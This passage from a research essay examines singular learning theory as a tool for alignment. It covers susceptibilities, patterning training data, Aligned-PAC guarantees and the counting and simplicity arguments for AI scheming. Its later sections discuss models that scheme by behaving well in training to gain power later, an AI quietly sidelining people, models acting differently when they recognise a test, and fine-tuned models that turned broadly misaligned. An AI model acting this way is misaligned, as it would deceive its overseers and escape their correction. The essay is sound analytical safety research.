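On ordinary pictures the two networks look almost the same, but only the second has stopped using the box. The method worked less well on a harder dataset with 100 classes, where some networks still followed the box nearly half the time after the picture had changed. The method also needs examples with and without the misleading cue, so the developer must already know the cue.

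### Programs as singularities

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) offers the most precise account of how geometry could reflect an internal algorithm. It concerns Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A universal machine can run any other machine, given a code for that machine's rules. Codes are discrete, so a program ordinarily has no continuous neighbourhood to study. The paper creates one by letting the universal machine misread each entry of the code with some probability. Exact programs then become points in a continuous space, an idea introduced in *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021).

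For each entry i of the code, let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which misreading that entry once makes the output wrong on input x. Murfet and Troiani replace the loss with a polynomial H that has the same degeneracy, and show that its second derivatives at a correct program are

∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2 × (average over inputs of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x))

Suppose a program has two entries, and each matters on half the inputs, with g = 1 on those inputs. If they matter on the same half, every second derivative is 1, so the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 2. If they matter on different halves, the mixed derivative is 0 and both eigenvalues are 1. The geometry therefore shows whether two parts of the program work together or handle separate cases.

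Programs with the same outputs can differ in degeneracy. If a program corrects its own errors, a single misreading has no effect, so many of the low-order terms disappear and the solution becomes more degenerate. The posterior can then favour that program over an equivalent one that doesn't correct its errors. SLT's notion of simplicity therefore differs from program length, since a program may need extra code to correct its errors.

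The average in the formula covers only inputs that occur in training. If the machine uses an entry only on other inputs, gᵢ is zero throughout. The geometry can then show that this part of the program is unused in training, but not what it would do after deployment. Murfet and Troiani's theorems are about noisy Turing machines, and the hoped-for extension to neural networks has not been proved.

### Why rare behaviour is hard to see

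Behaviour that occurs very rarely in training affects the geometry too little for present methods to detect. Suppose a network has learned a special response to one input in a million. If losing that response raised the loss on that input by 5 units, the average loss would rise by only 0.000005.

At the LLC estimator's standard setting, β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,400 for a million examples. Losing the response therefore adds about 0.36 to the exponent with which the sampler penalises excess loss. Parameter values without the response keep about 70 per cent of the weight they would otherwise have, so the sampler moves almost freely between parameter values with and without it. If losing the response raised the loss by the same amount per affected input but affected 1 per cent of inputs, it would add about 3,600 to the exponent, and the sampler would practically never lose the response.

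The ordinary posterior, with β = 1, is more sensitive. Its exponent is 5, which gives odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of keeping the response. But at Hoogland and colleagues' nβ of about 22, the response contributes only 0.0001 to the exponent. The sampler would probably never draw the input either, because 200 steps with 100 examples each have a 2 per cent chance of including it. Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimate is also insensitive to the response, because its usual limit of 0.01 is about 2,000 times the average change.

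Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general setting. They split the distribution of text into "modes", patterns that link a context to what follows it, and rank them by strength. They prove that removing the weak modes hardly changes LLC estimates, under assumptions about how weakly the model's gradients depend on those modes. In practice, the estimator therefore measures the geometry of a simplified version of the data. Weak patterns are not exactly the same as rare inputs, but the sampler can fail to resolve either.

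Chen and Murfet describe β as a resolution dial. The sampler can distinguish differences in average loss of about 1/(nβ), which is 0.000014 at the standard setting and 0.045 at Hoogland and colleagues' setting. Increasing β reveals finer detail but makes sampling slower. Researchers could instead estimate the LLC on data that often contain a particular trigger, but they would have to know which trigger to look for. If half the inputs contained it, the response would contribute about 181,000 to the exponent at the standard setting.

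### What a broader guarantee must assume

A guarantee beyond the training distribution has to include an assumption about which other situations matter. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, make this assumption explicit in a framework they call Aligned-PAC learning. They describe a developer's intentions by a large collection of requirements. Each has its own loss function ℓ, its own distribution of inputs D and a threshold τ for an acceptable loss. The aim is to find a model h that minimises the probability of failing a requirement drawn at random from a distribution T:

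P over (ℓ, D, τ) from T of [average of ℓ(h, x) over D > τ]

The motivating example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Suppose one model's better predictions on wide roads reduce its average loss by 0.00001, but its loss is 5 units higher on a hazard that occurs once in a million examples. Its average loss is still lower overall, so training favours it. If avoiding the hazard is a separate requirement, better predictions on wide roads can't compensate for failing it.

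The framework gives a simple test for a finished model with losses between 0 and 1. The developer draws 600 requirements at random and checks the model against each one on 35 fresh examples. If the model fails more than 1 per cent of all requirements by a margin of more than 0.1, it has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every check. The test needs only 21,000 examples, whatever the model's size or geometry. It is valid only if the developer finalises the model before testing and draws the requirements independently from T.

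Training a model to meet the requirements takes stronger assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that some model satisfies almost every requirement by a margin, and that the learning method finds a nearly optimal model for any weighting of the requirements. Their algorithm repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements the current model fails, and returns a random mixture of the models it has trained. They prove that the mixture meets all the *training* requirements. They leave open how many requirements a model must be trained on before it will meet new ones. A theory of what networks learn could help answer that question.

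The guarantee also depends on the choice of T. If no requirement in T covers a hazard, a model can pass every check and still fail when it meets that hazard. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements, but note that it might share blind spots with the model it is testing.

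## Tracing data to internal structure with susceptibilities

Even if developers cannot predict how a finished model will treat unfamiliar inputs, they may still be able to influence which solution training reaches. They already do this by choosing training data, but usually without knowing which data produce which structures inside the network. Daniel Murfet and colleagues have proposed measuring how each part of a network responds to each kind of data, then working backwards from a desired structure to the data that would produce it. They call the measured response a susceptibility, after magnetic susceptibility in physics, which is how strongly a material magnetises in a weak magnetic field.

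### What a susceptibility measures

Suppose we replace a small fraction h of the training data with data of another kind. The average loss changes from L to L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. Now choose any quantity φ that depends on the parameters, such as a single weight or the loss due to one part of the network. Its posterior average ⟨φ⟩ will usually change with h. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility χ as the rate of this change at h = 0, divided by nβ, the weight on the data in the posterior. They prove that

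χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The covariance is taken over the original posterior, so computing it doesn't require retraining the network or sampling a second posterior. The new data multiply the posterior weight of each parameter setting by e^(−nβhΔL), which is about 1 − nβhΔL when h is small, so settings that do well on the new data gain weight. If φ also tends to be high at those settings, its average rises, and the covariance measures how strong that tendency is.

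We can check the formula on the side-by-side network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose usual examples have x₁ = x₂ = 1 and correct answer 1. With a standard normal prior on each weight and a million of these examples, w₁ has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. Now replace k of the examples with the input (1, 0) and correct answer 1, for which the loss is ½(w₁ − 1)². The covariance of w₁ with this loss is −0.25, so the formula predicts that the mean of w₁ will rise by 0.25k. The predicted mean is 0.75 for k = 1, where the exact mean is 0.67, and 3 for k = 10, where the exact mean is 0.92. The formula correctly predicts an increase in both cases, but along a flat direction, even ten replaced examples in a million are too many for it to be accurate.

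### One attention head and one token

Baker and colleagues mostly choose φ to describe one component of the network, such as an attention head. For a head, φ is the rise in the average loss when only that head's weights change, as in the head's LLC. The susceptibility is therefore roughly the rate at which the head's LLC changes as the data change.

The smallest shift in the data gives extra weight to a single token y in a single context x. In outline, the calculation for one head and one token has three steps:

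1. Sample the head's weights around their trained values, using the same noisy gradient steps as for the LLC.
2. At each sample, record φ and the amount by which the loss on the token, −log p(y|x), exceeds the average loss.
3. Compute the covariance of these two numbers over all the samples and reverse its sign.

For example, suppose three samples raise the average loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the token's loss exceeds the average by 2.1, 2.3 and 2.5. The covariance is about 0.0013, so the susceptibility is −0.0013. Changes to the head that hurt the model's predictions in general also make this token less likely, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head works against the token, perhaps by promoting a different one. (Before interpreting the signs, the researchers subtract each head's average over all tokens.)

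If φ is instead the loss on another example, the same covariance estimates how training on one example affects the model's prediction on the other. Baker and colleagues note that this is the Bayesian form of an influence function, an established tool for tracing a model's predictions to its training data. Their contribution is to trace the data's effect on parts of the model.

### Recovering a known circuit

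Baker and colleagues tested the method on the small two-layer transformer whose training stages Hoogland and colleagues had tracked. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several collections of text and computed the susceptibility of every head to every token. They then used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in these susceptibilities.

The first component accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. It was nearly the same for every head and mainly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. The second component accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but it separated the heads of the known induction circuit from all the others. This separation appeared in all four models trained from different random seeds. In the data, the second component contrasted word endings with induction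 patterns, in which an uncommon pair of tokens repeats an earlier one.

The agreement across seeds makes a coincidence unlikely, and the analysis used no information about which heads belonged to the circuit. But the researchers already knew the circuit from earlier work, and without that knowledge few people would have singled out a component that explained less than 2 per cent of the variation. The third component's match with heads that help to close brackets was less clear. The susceptibilities carried information that simpler measurements lacked, since they hardly correlated with a token's loss or with the change in that loss when the researchers disabled the head.

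### Clusters in a larger model

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 collections of text. This gave each token a list of numbers, one per attention head. They linked tokens with similar lists, then searched for groups with many internal links and few links to other tokens.

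The search found 510 clusters. Some separated different uses of the same token, such as an asterisk that means multiplication and one that marks italics. Others grouped different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Gordon and colleagues explain this using Chen and Murfet's "modes", or patterns in text. They show that a token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the network's responses to these modes. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore be close together, and so should tokens that the network has not learned to distinguish.

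Gordon and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen clusters and found that in most of them a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the tokens. They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) matched a feature. The features came from the larger Pythia-70M because none were available for the 14-million-parameter model, which may have affected the match rate. The researchers caution that the comparison shows some consistency between the methods but no one-to-one correspondence.

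Finally, Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters from the small model still held together, while random groups of tokens did not. But when they searched for clusters in the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358. A larger model presumably responds to more patterns, so the number should have gone up. They suggest that sampling gets harder and distances get noisier as models grow, and that the additional modes may blur the clusters. Whatever the reason, the low count is a concern for using the method on much larger models.

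### Working backwards to the data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, turn the calculation around. Put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with one row for each measurement of the network and one column for each kind of data. Leaving out the factor nβ, a small change dh in the mix of data changes the measurements by dμ = χ dh. To find the data that would produce a desired change, they solve for dh:

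dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the matrix, which gives the smallest change in the data that comes as close as possible to the target. The matrix pairs patterns in the data with patterns in the network, and each pair has a strength σ. The required change is proportional to 1/σ, so a structure that responds a tenth as strongly needs a change ten times as large. The formula is only accurate for small changes, so it may be inaccurate for weakly coupled structures. Some targets cannot be reached because no available change in the data affects them.

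Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit. They scored training tokens on the second component and changed the loss weight of those with strongly negative scores, which were mostly induction patterns. They trained four models at each of the weights 0, 1, 2 and 4. The models with a weight of 1 were the control, and the others differed from them only in the weighting.

With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. The heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns were about a tenth of normal size, and in the one run analysed, the second component accounted for 0.98 per cent of the variation, compared with 2.96 per cent in a control run. With higher weights, the circuit formed earlier and its induction heads attended more strongly to the token after an earlier match. The control models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with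 a weight of 4 often had three.

The reweighting clearly caused these differences, but it had side effects. In the runs Wang and Murfet compared, every reweighted model had a higher loss on the original text than the control. Suppressing the circuit also altered the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. It is not very surprising that a model fails to learn to continue repeated phrases when those phrases no longer count in training. A simple rule that ignored repeated phrases might have worked as well, but Wang and Murfet don't report comparing their method with one.

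### Counting brackets or checking their order

Their second experiment is more relevant to alignment because the training data fit two rules equally well. In a task from Li and colleagues (2025), small transformers decide whether a string of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. The training set leaves out strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network can get every training example right by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. On the excluded strings, networks that check the nesting score close to 1, and networks that count score close to 0.

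Since both rules fit perfectly, the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC. To encourage nesting, we need examples that raise the counting solution's LLC more than the nesting solution's. Wang and Murfet show that, under simplifying conditions, the best change in an example's weight is proportional to the difference between the example's susceptibilities at the two solutions.

Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 training examples on 30 of Li and colleagues' networks, then compared the three networks that scored highest on the excluded strings with the three that scored lowest. Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one kind, and partway through, closing brackets tend to outnumber opening ones. Wang and Murfet predicted that almost nested strings would raise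 the LLC of nesting and that almost equal strings would raise the LLC of counting. Both rules correctly reject both kinds, so neither kind is direct evidence of which rule is right.

The researchers removed more than a third of the badly nested examples from one copy of the training set, and about two-thirds from another, and filled the gaps with copies of newly generated strings of one kind or the other. They then trained 100 networks on each version, using ten random seeds and ten orderings of the data:

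| Training data | Mean score on the excluded strings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | Most networks count, some check nesting |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 | All 100 networks count |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 | More networks check nesting |

These are large effects from data that both rules classify the same way. But the LLC estimates support the proposed explanation in only one of the two cases. As predicted, "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of networks that check nesting and barely affected the rest. "Almost equal" strings were expected to raise the LLC of networks that count, but they lowered the LLC of every kind of network, with the largest drop in networks that check nesting. The balance still moved towards nesting, but not for the reason the researchers had predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large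 for a formula that assumes small changes.

They also present the experiments as evidence that SGD favours the same solutions as the posterior. But differences in how fast gradient descent learns each rule could also explain the result, as they could for Carroll and colleagues' transformers.

The first intervention eliminated nesting completely, while the second left the average network wrong on half of the excluded strings. Wang and Murfet attribute this difference to the rarity of almost nested strings. In 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal, so adding more almost nested strings changes the data more.

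The main difficulty for alignment is that the method started from networks whose rules the researchers already knew. They used the excluded strings to identify those networks, and anyone with correct labels for those strings could add them to the training set instead. The method would be more useful if researchers could use a small model, where they know both solutions, to identify helpful data and then apply that data to a larger model where they don't, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

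### What alignment would require

Computing the susceptibilities in the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion forward passes, in each of which the network processes one sample. That is roughly 500 times the 15 million or so needed to train the small language model once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the compute needed for training grows with the square of a model's size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed set of tokens grows only in proportion to size. But their experiment needed a score for a sizeable share of the training tokens, and larger models train on more tokens. If researchers had to measure the same share, the ratio would stay at around 500. Wang and Murfet propose training a second model to predict the susceptibilities, which might avoid this. Baker and colleagues also note that each component needs its own sampling run, and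 larger models have more components.

Few studies have compared susceptibilities with simpler methods. Hitchcock and colleagues compared them with the loss, the size of its gradient, and the overlap between two gradients in a transformer that models grids of occupied and empty cells. None of the three predicted which data would speed up learning as cleanly as susceptibilities did, although the overlap between gradients showed some of the same structure. A fairer test for patterning would give influence functions and susceptibilities the same budget and compare the retrained models. Hitchcock and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically test how much their results depend on the sampler's settings.

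*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises a related objection. Susceptibilities are averages over a posterior around one set of weights, so they don't show how much the response would vary across several continuations of training. Retraining from many seeds, as in the bracket experiment, partly answers this, but only after the compute for those runs has been used.

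Patterning is harder in reinforcement learning because a policy's actions affect the data it learns from, so a reweighting that suits the policy early in training may not suit it later. Wang and Murfet hope to use patterning to make unwanted policies more complex, since training may otherwise favor them for their simplicity, but they have not tried this on any policy. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) comes closer to current alignment methods by applying patterning to reward models, which learn from human or machine preferences to score a language model's answers. It computes a covariance for every pair of answers in the preference data, then uses these covariances to set each pair's weight when retraining the reward model to remove a bias.

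It is also unclear which internal structures developers should aim for. One example Wang and Murfet give of an honesty requirement is that no component should respond to patterns of deception in the data. To apply it, developers would need examples that cover the kinds of deception they are worried about. The requirement might also be the wrong one, because a model must respond to deceptive text in some way to recognise it. Wang and Murfet describe these uses as prospective and say the link from their measurements to safety still needs study.

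### Who is pursuing the programme

The research organisation Timaeus produced most of this work, including the papers on clusters and patterning. Much of its leadership has helped found Resolution, a non-profit that launched as Sequent. Resolution brings together researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates its founding to June 2026. The founding team includes Murfet and his Timaeus colleagues Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi.

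Singular learning theory is one of several research areas that Resolution lists, so the programme will probably continue there alongside other approaches, such as having AI systems debate each other under human supervision. The founders write that the theory might give them the "knobs" for influencing a model but not the right settings, which they hope to get from research on supervising AI systems. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the philanthropic funder has committed $108 million, and another $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The money will pay for small and medium-sized experiments but not large training runs, so testing patterning during the training of a frontier model would need an AI company's cooperation.

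## The argument that training can prefer a simpler, misaligned solution

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explain why Wang and Murfet worry about simple but unwanted policies. They argue that training could end at a misaligned solution even if the developers had specified everything they wanted, so that the intended behaviour had a lower loss than any alternative. This differs from underspecification, where other behaviours have a loss as low as the intended one.

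The argument has five premises:

1. The intended behaviour is the best solution, but it is complex.
2. A simpler solution approximates it, with a slightly higher loss.
3. With a limited amount of data, the Bayesian posterior favours the simpler solution.
4. SGD tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours.
5. The simpler solution is dangerous.

The premise about the posterior is a theorem that holds under certain conditions. The premise about SGD is a hypothesis that some measurements support, and the other premises are conjectures.

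### How well supported the premises are

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together point to one way of behaving. A model would have to represent many rules, edge cases and moral distinctions to follow them all accurately, whereas a heuristic that complies on most training inputs could use fewer effective parameters. This is plausible, and researchers have found such heuristics in simpler tasks, for instance in the BERT models that judged sentence pairs by their shared words. But we can't infer from those results how the LLC of an aligned language model would compare with that of a misaligned one.

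The preference for the simpler solution follows from the free energy formula, which describes the limit of large n. The argument works only if the preference also holds at moderate n, so Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that the lower-order terms cancel. The theorem's variance condition may also fail here.

For SGD, they adopt the bridging hypothesis, which matches training steps to sample sizes and for which the evidence is mixed. They rely mainly on an experiment by Carroll and colleagues, in which transformers approached ridge regression before memorising. Ridge regression was the simpler solution and the one that handled new tasks, so the experiment illustrates a preference for simplicity but doesn't show that this preference is dangerous.

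Even if the hypothesis is right, the simpler solution might be temporary, with the model leaving it as training continues. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that the model might also stay at that solution, which is plausible because a network can be unable to cross a loss barrier later in training. They add that developers often compress finished models to run them on phones or robots. Compression tends to give up some accuracy for lower complexity, so it could push a model towards the simpler solution after training.

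The argument includes two main reasons to think that a simpler solution could be dangerous. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals, such as gaining power, are useful for almost any final goal. If the training data contain many examples of this pattern, a network may learn it deeply. The other is what Murfet calls the "Queen's dilemma". A superhuman AI that has learned that people make comparatively poor decisions might sideline them without ever openly contradicting them.

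These are possibilities, and a simple solution could also be harmless. For example, a model that refuses every question about poisons follows a simpler rule than one that distinguishes toxicologists from poisoners, and its mistakes mostly just annoy users. The closest measured case of training favouring a harmful solution is emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples can favour broad misbehaviour over narrow misbehaviour.

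### What the numbers imply

The simpler solution has more posterior weight if its loss per example is higher than the intended solution's by less than Δλ log n / n, where n is the number of training examples and Δλ is the difference between the two solutions' learning coefficients. For pre-training on 10 trillion tokens with a Δλ of one million, this limit is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per token.

Suppose each mistake divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7, which raises the loss on that token by 1. The simpler solution can then make up to about 30 million mistakes during pre-training and still be preferred. That is about 300 novels' worth of tokens in a dataset the size of 100 million novels. Counting documents instead of tokens better fits the theory's assumption of independent examples but barely changes the limit, which is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per token if each document has 1,000 tokens.

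The Δλ of a million is a guess, and the limit grows in proportion to it. A Δλ of a billion would raise the limit to 0.003, which is no longer negligible.

For fine-tuning on 100,000 examples with a Δλ of 100, the limit is about 0.0115 per example. This is nearly 4,000 times the pre-training limit, even though Δλ is 10,000 times smaller.

It is easier to see what this means by asking how many examples have to distinguish the two solutions. Suppose they differ in only one kind of situation, where each mistake by the simpler solution raises the loss by 5, and handling that situation properly adds 100 to λ. The posterior then favours the intended solution once the data contain more than 100 log n / 5 such situations:

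| Size of dataset | Relevant examples needed | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 138 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 230 | 0.23% |
| 10 million | 322 | 0.003% |
| 10 trillion | 599 | 0.000000006% |

The number of examples needed barely depends on the size of the dataset. A pre-training set will contain 600 examples of almost any common situation, but in a fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples, about a seventh would have to cover this one situation.

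If no examples distinguish the two solutions, their losses are equal and, to leading order, the simpler one is more probable at every n. With a Δλ of 100, the odds in its favour are 10⁵⁰⁰ to 1 at 100,000 examples and 10⁶⁰⁰ to 1 at a million. The intended behaviour is then no longer the single best solution, so the problem is underspecification after all.

The argument is therefore weak for behaviour that pre-training data test often. It is much stronger for the small post-training datasets that developers use for much of their alignment work, and for situations that the data rarely test.

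Fine-tuning also starts from pre-trained weights, which may already be much closer to one solution than to the other. The formula includes this head start in its constant terms. If the intended solution begins with e⁵⁰⁰ times as much prior weight as the simpler one, the limit for 100,000 examples falls from 0.0115 to 0.0065. An equal head start for the simpler solution raises it to 0.0165.

### Counting possible schemers

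A misaligned model could avoid a higher loss by behaving well throughout training. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "scheming" for a model that understands how people are training it and performs well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He estimates a probability of about 25 per cent that a model is scheming if it is goal-directed, aware of its situation, somewhat more capable than humans, and has been through standard training on varied, long tasks.

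One reason to expect scheming is a counting argument. Almost any long-term goal could lead a model to scheme, if scheming is a good way to gain power, whereas only fairly specific goals make a model perform well without scheming. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible models that do well in training, so training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because it assumes that SGD is equally likely to select any of the individual models. He compares it to guessing that Bob had Chinese food for dinner because there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, even though Bob prefers Mexican food. He also imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent at least halves the number of goals still possible, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome those odds, and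 a large training run may take more than a million steps.

Differences in the learning coefficient λ can outweigh a count in the same way. When n is a million, 5 log n is about 69, and so is the natural logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰. If every non-scheming solution had a λ lower by 5, this would roughly cancel the schemers' 2¹⁰⁰-fold advantage in numbers, while the same difference in the schemers' favor would roughly square it.

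Carlsmith finds a "hazy" argument more persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so without a good reason to think training will avoid them all, he gives the possibility substantial weight. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled.

Another version of the argument appeals directly to simplicity. In *How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) notes that researchers poorly understand the inductive biases of machine learning, its tendencies to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. He therefore considers both the case where training is highly path-dependent and the case where it isn't. As Carlsmith describes Hubinger's simplified analysis, a model's complexity is the sum of the complexity of its world model, its planning method and its goal, and schemers differ from other models only in their goals. Since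 a schemer can have almost any goal, training can select a very simple one.

Carlsmith doubts that having a simpler goal makes a schemer much simpler overall. A schemer and an aligned model both need detailed concepts of honesty and human values, so the schemer can be simpler only in how it connects those concepts to its motivation. It also has to work out why good performance serves its goal and watch for chances to escape. He guesses that the burden of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

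Even if scheming lowered λ by a million, an increase in loss of more than 3 × 10⁻⁶ per token would be enough for the posterior to disfavor it after 10 trillion tokens. But scheming might well arise in later training on far fewer examples, where it would take a larger increase in loss to outweigh the lower λ.

### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, respond with a parallel counting argument whose conclusion is false. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions are wrong on nearly every question outside the examples. A counting argument would predict that networks memorise their examples and fail on new ones,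 yet they generalise. Networks that fail in this way exist, often close in parameter space to ones that generalise, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event gets a probability of 50 per cent. Belrose and Pope also reject the hazy argument, because there seemed to be many ways for a network to overfit too, yet networks usually generalise. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

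This is a strong objection to the strict argument, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1 per cent. Carlsmith replied that it had been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had the evidence. We can infer little about scheming from the fact that networks generalise unless we know which bias makes them do so and whether it also works against schemers.

Belrose and Pope do suggest some biases of this kind. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be poor at the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. This argument is weaker for models that reason at length in text, because they can spread a chain of reasoning over many passes through the network. Belrose and Pope also point out that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour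 abruptly in response to subtle cues.

They also doubt that a model has a separate goal that training could swap for a simpler one. They see a goal as mostly a convenient description of behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it searched through more and more plans, they think it would tell staff to clean the operating room forever rather than blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. The example shows that a system can use an internal score to choose plans without forming a coherent plan to maximise that score, but it leaves open what happens in models trained to plan over long periods.

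Belrose and Pope conclude that training only has to produce systems that behave well in situations they are likely to encounter. Much of the concern about alignment involves unlikely situations, so their standard leaves out part of the problem.

### Whether a bias towards simple functions is reassuring

Simple functions take up more of parameter space, as in Skalse's account, so counting parameter settings gives a different result from counting functions. If 100 bits describe a network completely, a rule that fixes 20 of them leaves 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ networks follow it. Only 2⁴⁰ networks follow a rule that fixes 60 bits.

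Steven Byrnes made this point in a 2025 discussion beneath the essay, calling counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin" and crediting Hubinger with the same reply. On this view, a correct counting argument predicts that networks generalise, so the addition example doesn't refute it.

Another participant asked what counting solutions still adds if we weight them all by simplicity. He gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. He also cited the coin game, where moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to make the agent go for the coin. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. This is consistent with the fine-tuning calculation, since 2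 per cent of 100,000 examples is 2,000, well above the 230 needed in the table.

Byrnes replied that the agent in the coin game could not scheme. For a model that can scheme, every goal is compatible with perfect training performance, because giving the right answers is the best way to pursue any of them. Extra examples would then not separate the intended goal from the others, and a preference for simplicity could favour a goal that nobody wants. He accepted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence for catastrophe if we can rule out scheming for other reasons.

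A third participant thought that unwanted generalisations would vastly outnumber wanted ones under any reasonable account of the network's biases. The second participant asked why, in that case, deep learning works so well in practice. For example, language models follow instructions in languages that were missing from their instruction data. But he agreed that the simplest generalisation isn't necessarily the intended one.

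A bias towards simplicity is therefore reassuring only when the intended behaviour is the simplest one that fits the data, as it apparently was in the coin game once the coin moved. Nobody knows whether this is true for a model capable of scheming, and *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) shows that people are still debating this form of argument.

### Whether alignment needs a theory

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also respond to two views that would make their programme pointless. One is that empirical methods are enough, since machine learning has come this far with very little theory of how networks generalise, and alignment might do the same.

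Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply with the history of the steam engine. Engineers built the early engines largely by tinkering. As they raised temperatures and pressures, fatal accidents led the British and French governments to investigate, and safety came to require a deeper theory of thermodynamics. Nuclear power stations depend even more on theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect advanced AI to push the world similarly far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it.

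The analogy is a good reason to want some theory, but it doesn't show that singular learning theory is the right one or that it will be ready in time. The arithmetic also partly supports the empirical view, because if a few hundred relevant examples are enough to favour the intended behaviour, developers can collect them without knowing anything about λ. They still need theory, or some other help, for situations they haven't thought of and for models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

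The other view is that nobody will ever understand these systems well enough, so researchers should work on safeguards and policy instead. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that sparse autoencoders have already found interpretable structure in large language models. They suggest that larger models might even be easier to interpret, if they converge on simpler, shared structures. Gordon and colleagues' method found fewer clusters in larger models, which is a small piece of evidence against that suggestion, at least for present tools.

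Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may well be out of reach. They take some hope from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who studied the interiors of stars even though he wrote in 1926 that they seemed less accessible than anything else in the universe. Unlike Eddington, researchers can directly inspect what they study, since they can read every weight of a network, but they still have to work out what the weights mean.

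## Emergent misalignment as a more stable solution

Nobody has compared an aligned language model with a simpler misaligned one in the way the simplicity argument requires. But researchers have compared two solutions to the same harmful fine-tuning data: a narrow one, where the model misbehaves only in the field the data cover, and a broad one, where it misbehaves in many fields. In emergent misalignment, ordinary training leads to the broad solution.

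### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with code that had security flaws. The users in the examples hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a broader set of 48.

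To measure these rates, researchers usually have a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on similar insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, and found no broad misbehaviour. This suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. But *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version does misbehave when a prompt resembles its training prompts.

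### Two solutions to the same medical data

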